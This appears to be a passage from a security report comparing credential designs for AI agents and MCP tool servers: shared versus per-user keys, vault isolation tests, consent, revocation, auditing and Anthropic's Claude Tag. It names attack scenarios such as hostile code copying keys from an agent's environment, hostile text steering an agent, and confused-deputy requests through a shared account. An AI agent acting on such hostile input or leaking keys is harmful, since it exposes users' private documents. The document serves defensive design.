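| Hostile code tries to copy the key from Ana's environment | 100,000: the copy opens everything | 0: the environment holds no key | 500: the copy opens Ana's documents | 0: the environment holds no key |
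| One key leaks by another route, such as a server's log | 100,000: the key opens everything | 100,000: the key opens everything | 500: the key opens one user's documents | 500: the key opens one user's documents |
| A thief empties the store of keys | 100,000: one key is enough | 100,000: one key is enough | 100,000: 200 keys × 500 documents | 100,000: 200 keys × 500 documents |

Even when a shared key is kept outside the environment, the server can still use it for the wrong user. If a developer forgets the permission check, Ben can ask for any of his colleagues' 99,500 documents, and the server will use the key to fetch them. That omission exposes as many documents as the theft of all 200 per-user keys. Researchers have found missing checks in a large share of published servers, so operators should take this row of the table seriously.

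A per-user key inside the environment limits the loss to Ana's 500 documents, but anyone who copies the key can also open whatever she writes until somebody cancels the key. Her other accounts may be at risk too if she uses skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts for agents. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), many agent programs run skills directly on the user's computer, with access to the keys stored there.

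A per-user key outside the environment has the lowest count in every row, or ties for it. It also limits the damage better when two failures happen together. If hostile text steers Ana's agent and the server has also lost its permission check, an attacker can reach all 100,000 documents when the key outside the environment is shared, but still only Ana's 500 when it is per-user. This assumes that the server picks the right key for each caller.

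The tool server's own permission check is still useful with per-user keys. If the document service stopped checking permissions, the tool server could still refuse Ben's request for Ana's file. It couldn't if the key were inside the environment, because code there could use the key to contact the document service directly.

No design in the table withstands a breach of the credential store. Operators can divide the store, and four stores with 50 users each would limit one theft to 25,000 documents. If employees keep their keys only on their own laptops, there is no central store, and a thief gets 500 documents per laptop.

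Another defence is to make stolen credentials useless elsewhere. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends short-lived tokens with proof of possession, which requires the sender to prove it also holds a matching secret key. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested a small broker that issues such tokens, each with narrow permissions and tied to a person's sign-in. The broker blocked four kinds of attack, including token theft and the confused deputy, that succeeded in an ordinary agent setup. The test covered only the paper's own prototype in four scenarios, so it shows that the method can work but not how it would perform in a large company.

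### A test of isolation

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a commercial vault made by their own employer, Corvic AI. On 27 September 2026 they ran code in the product's sandbox to look for a connected service's credential. They didn't find it in 20 environment variables, 12 common credential paths or the headers of outgoing requests. A request to GitHub still succeeded, because the vault added the credential outside the sandbox. The vault didn't attach the credential to requests sent to three unrelated testing services that return the headers they receive.

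All 16 security checks passed, but the researchers describe isolation as "necessary rather than sufficient". They scored eight threats before and after adding the vault by multiplying ratings of likelihood and impact. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the judgment of the vendor's employees, though the small drop for excessive permissions is unfavorable to their product.

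The test left out redirects and attacks from an approved service, so it doesn't rule out some of the leaks that have affected other credential holders. During the test, the vault also sent one service's key in a header when the service expected it in the web address, so the request failed. No secret leaked, but an operator with dozens of connections will have to find and fix setup errors like this.

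### What the designs cost to run

**Consent.** An administrator can set up a shared key once for everybody, but per-user access needs each person's approval. According to Microsoft's *Set up authentication for Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools*, its Foundry platform for building agents asks each user to approve each new tool connection in a project, normally once. With 200 users and 10 connections, that is up to 2,000 approvals. If a user declines, the tool call fails. The Coalition for Secure AI warns of consent fatigue, where people who receive too many prompts approve them without reading.

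An agent that starts work at 3 a.m. has no user present to approve anything. The operator can collect approvals in advance and store renewable tokens, but then has to protect that store.

**Revocation.** When Ana leaves the company, an administrator can cancel her per-user access without affecting anyone else, an advantage that Solace's *Secure User-Delegated Tool Access* stresses. If every employee has a copy of a shared key, replacing it means changing each person's settings, which Errico and colleagues call infeasible for large teams. If the shared key is kept on a gateway (a service that all tool calls pass through), the administrator only has to replace it once. But after a breach of the store, the company with per-user keys has to cancel 200 keys and ask 200 people to sign in again.

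The operator also has to find out how long each service's tokens last and how to cancel them. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) points out that the protocol doesn't mandate rules for renewing, revoking or reusing tokens.

**Auditing.** With a shared key, the document service's log shows the same account for all 200 users. To learn who opened a file, an investigator has to match that log with the tool server's records, but the NSA found that many MCP implementations record little or nothing. Per-user credentials put Ana's name in the document service's log, and delegation tokens can add her agent's name.

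**Latency.** Extra checks slow down agents that make many calls. Nwodo and Garg (2026) say in *Governance as Infrastructure* that an authorization service must answer in single-digit milliseconds, thousands of times per task, or teams will bypass it. At 5 milliseconds each, checks on 1,000 sequential calls add 5 seconds to a task. If each check needed a 100-millisecond trip to the company's sign-in service, they would add 100 seconds.

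Operators can avoid most of those network trips by verifying token signatures on their own server. Microsoft (2026) describes a customer that required this and whose system also checked each user's ID against the list of people allowed to read each document. Errico and colleagues expect a gateway to add little delay compared with the model's response time, but they give no measurements.

**Availability.** If every call goes through a gateway or vault, an outage there can stop all of them. Box's *Securing your MCP servers* lists this as a drawback of a central sign-in proxy, along with delay and extra infrastructure. The operator has to decide in advance whether calls continue without checks when the gateway fails, and calls for private documents should stop.

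**Missing support.** Some services offer no per-user credentials, so the operator has to use a shared account, as MintMCP's *Authentication & Identity* recommends. An agent may also lose per-user access when it moves to another product. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, an agent that passes on each user's sign-in in Foundry stops doing so when a developer publishes it to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The tool server then receives every request under one shared identity. A server that relied on per-user credentials could then treat 200 people as one, so the operator needs to repeat the two-account test after such a move.

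### The case for shared accounts

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) makes the fullest argument for shared accounts. Claude Tag puts the Claude model into Slack, a workplace chat service, where everyone in a channel can give it work. Anthropic argues that having the agent act as the user fails there for two reasons. Several people may steer one task, so no single person's permissions are right for all of it. Agents also continue scheduled work long after the person who requested it has logged off.

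An administrator gives Claude its own accounts and decides what each channel can reach. A proxy adds the credentials outside the sandbox, so the key is shared but kept out of the sandbox. Anthropic lets administrators restrict a key to one host, one part of a site or read-only requests. Claude uses no personal credentials, so a channel can't give people access to somebody's private files.

The drawback is that a channel member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel has access. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests limiting each channel to what its least-privileged member may see. That works for files a whole team shares. In the 200-user example, no document is open to everyone, so a channel with all 200 employees should have access to none of the 100,000 documents.

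In one-to-one messages, Claude uses the user's own connections instead of a shared account. According to Anthropic's current documentation for the product, which is still in public beta, a user can also let Claude use her connections for her own task in a channel. Other people's requests in the same thread still run with the channel's access. Anthropic also plans to add a check that would allow an action only if both the channel and the person asking have permission.

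MCP Gateway Registry's *Multi-Tenant Data Isolation Architecture* (2026) defends using a shared account behind a gateway, even for private data. The gateway verifies each user's token and calls the tool servers with its own credential, adding a header that names the user. Each tool server must filter its data by that name. The project argues that the operator can replace the gateway's key without disturbing users, that the header records who made each request, and that the gateway controls which servers each person can use.

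These features are convenient, but the gateway doesn't filter the documents. If a server ignores the header, the shared key can expose all 100,000 documents. The server must also accept the header only from the gateway. The gateway's key has to open the documents of all 200 users, although the project describes it as limited in scope.

In a simpler case from Box, a finance team's reporting agent needs the same curated set of documents no matter which team member is using it. A service account that can open only those documents works well here, and a missing per-user check would do no harm because every team member may read all of them.

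### The case for per-user sign-in

Nwodo and Garg call using one broad credential for every tool call the most corrosive mistake an operator can make, because other controls depend on knowing who the caller is. They want a new authorization decision for each call, based on the user, the agent, the record and the chain of people and programs that passed on the request. The audit record should include that whole chain, the rule that allowed the call, and whether the caller was entitled to each state handle used.

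Curity, which sells identity software, raises a similar objection to Claude Tag in *AI Agent Access Control*. It agrees that an agent needs its own identity, but Claude Tag's accounts keep their access between tasks, and when a request comes from a channel, the systems they connect to don't receive the requester's identity. Curity would issue a credential for each task that names both the agent and the person. Anthropic's planned check on the requester would meet part of this objection, but the accounts would still keep their access between tasks.

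In *Multi-User MCP in Production*, Gurnani warns that a shared account can bypass permissions a company has already set up. An agent using one can read Slack channels that its user never joined and post comments under the wrong name, even though nothing has malfunctioned. He accepts shared accounts for tools such as a weather service, where users have no separate permissions.

Gurnani calls a store of users' tokens a "high-value breach target". To avoid one, he suggests that each client send the user's credential with every request and that the gateway forward it only to servers the operator has chosen. The gateway then has no stored tokens to steal, but the client still has to hold the credential. If the client runs beside the model's code, the design puts a per-user key inside the environment. Gurnani also describes forwarding the user's sign-in token itself, which MCP's rules forbid tool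 servers to do.

Keycard's *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent*, another vendor's article, proposes a sensible middle position. The agent handles a person's request with that person's authority, through a credential that expires within minutes, and uses its own account for unsupervised scheduled work. That leaves requests in shared channels as the main disagreement with Anthropic. For private documents, the per-user side has the better argument, because a shared account can protect them only if the tool server's code has no mistakes.

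### When one safeguard is enough

Credential isolation can be enough if everyone who can call the server is allowed to read everything its key can access. This is true of a public documentation search and of the finance team's agent. The key should be read-only if the agent doesn't need to change anything.

Server-side checks don't need a separate broker if the assistant only calls a remote tool server and never runs code, because the server already holds the key where the model can't read it. If the service behind the server offers only a shared key, the operator should add a second barrier, such as a database rule that filters rows by user.

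A per-user key inside the environment may be acceptable for one person working on her own computer, if the key is narrow, expires soon and gives access only to things she could tolerate losing. It is a poor choice for a hosted service that runs model-written code for many people. That service needs per-user credentials outside the environment and its own permission checks.

If an operator now keeps a shared key inside the environment, moving the key outside lowers two of the five counts in that column of the table, while replacing it with per-user keys lowers four. Switching to per-user keys should therefore usually come first where the services support them.
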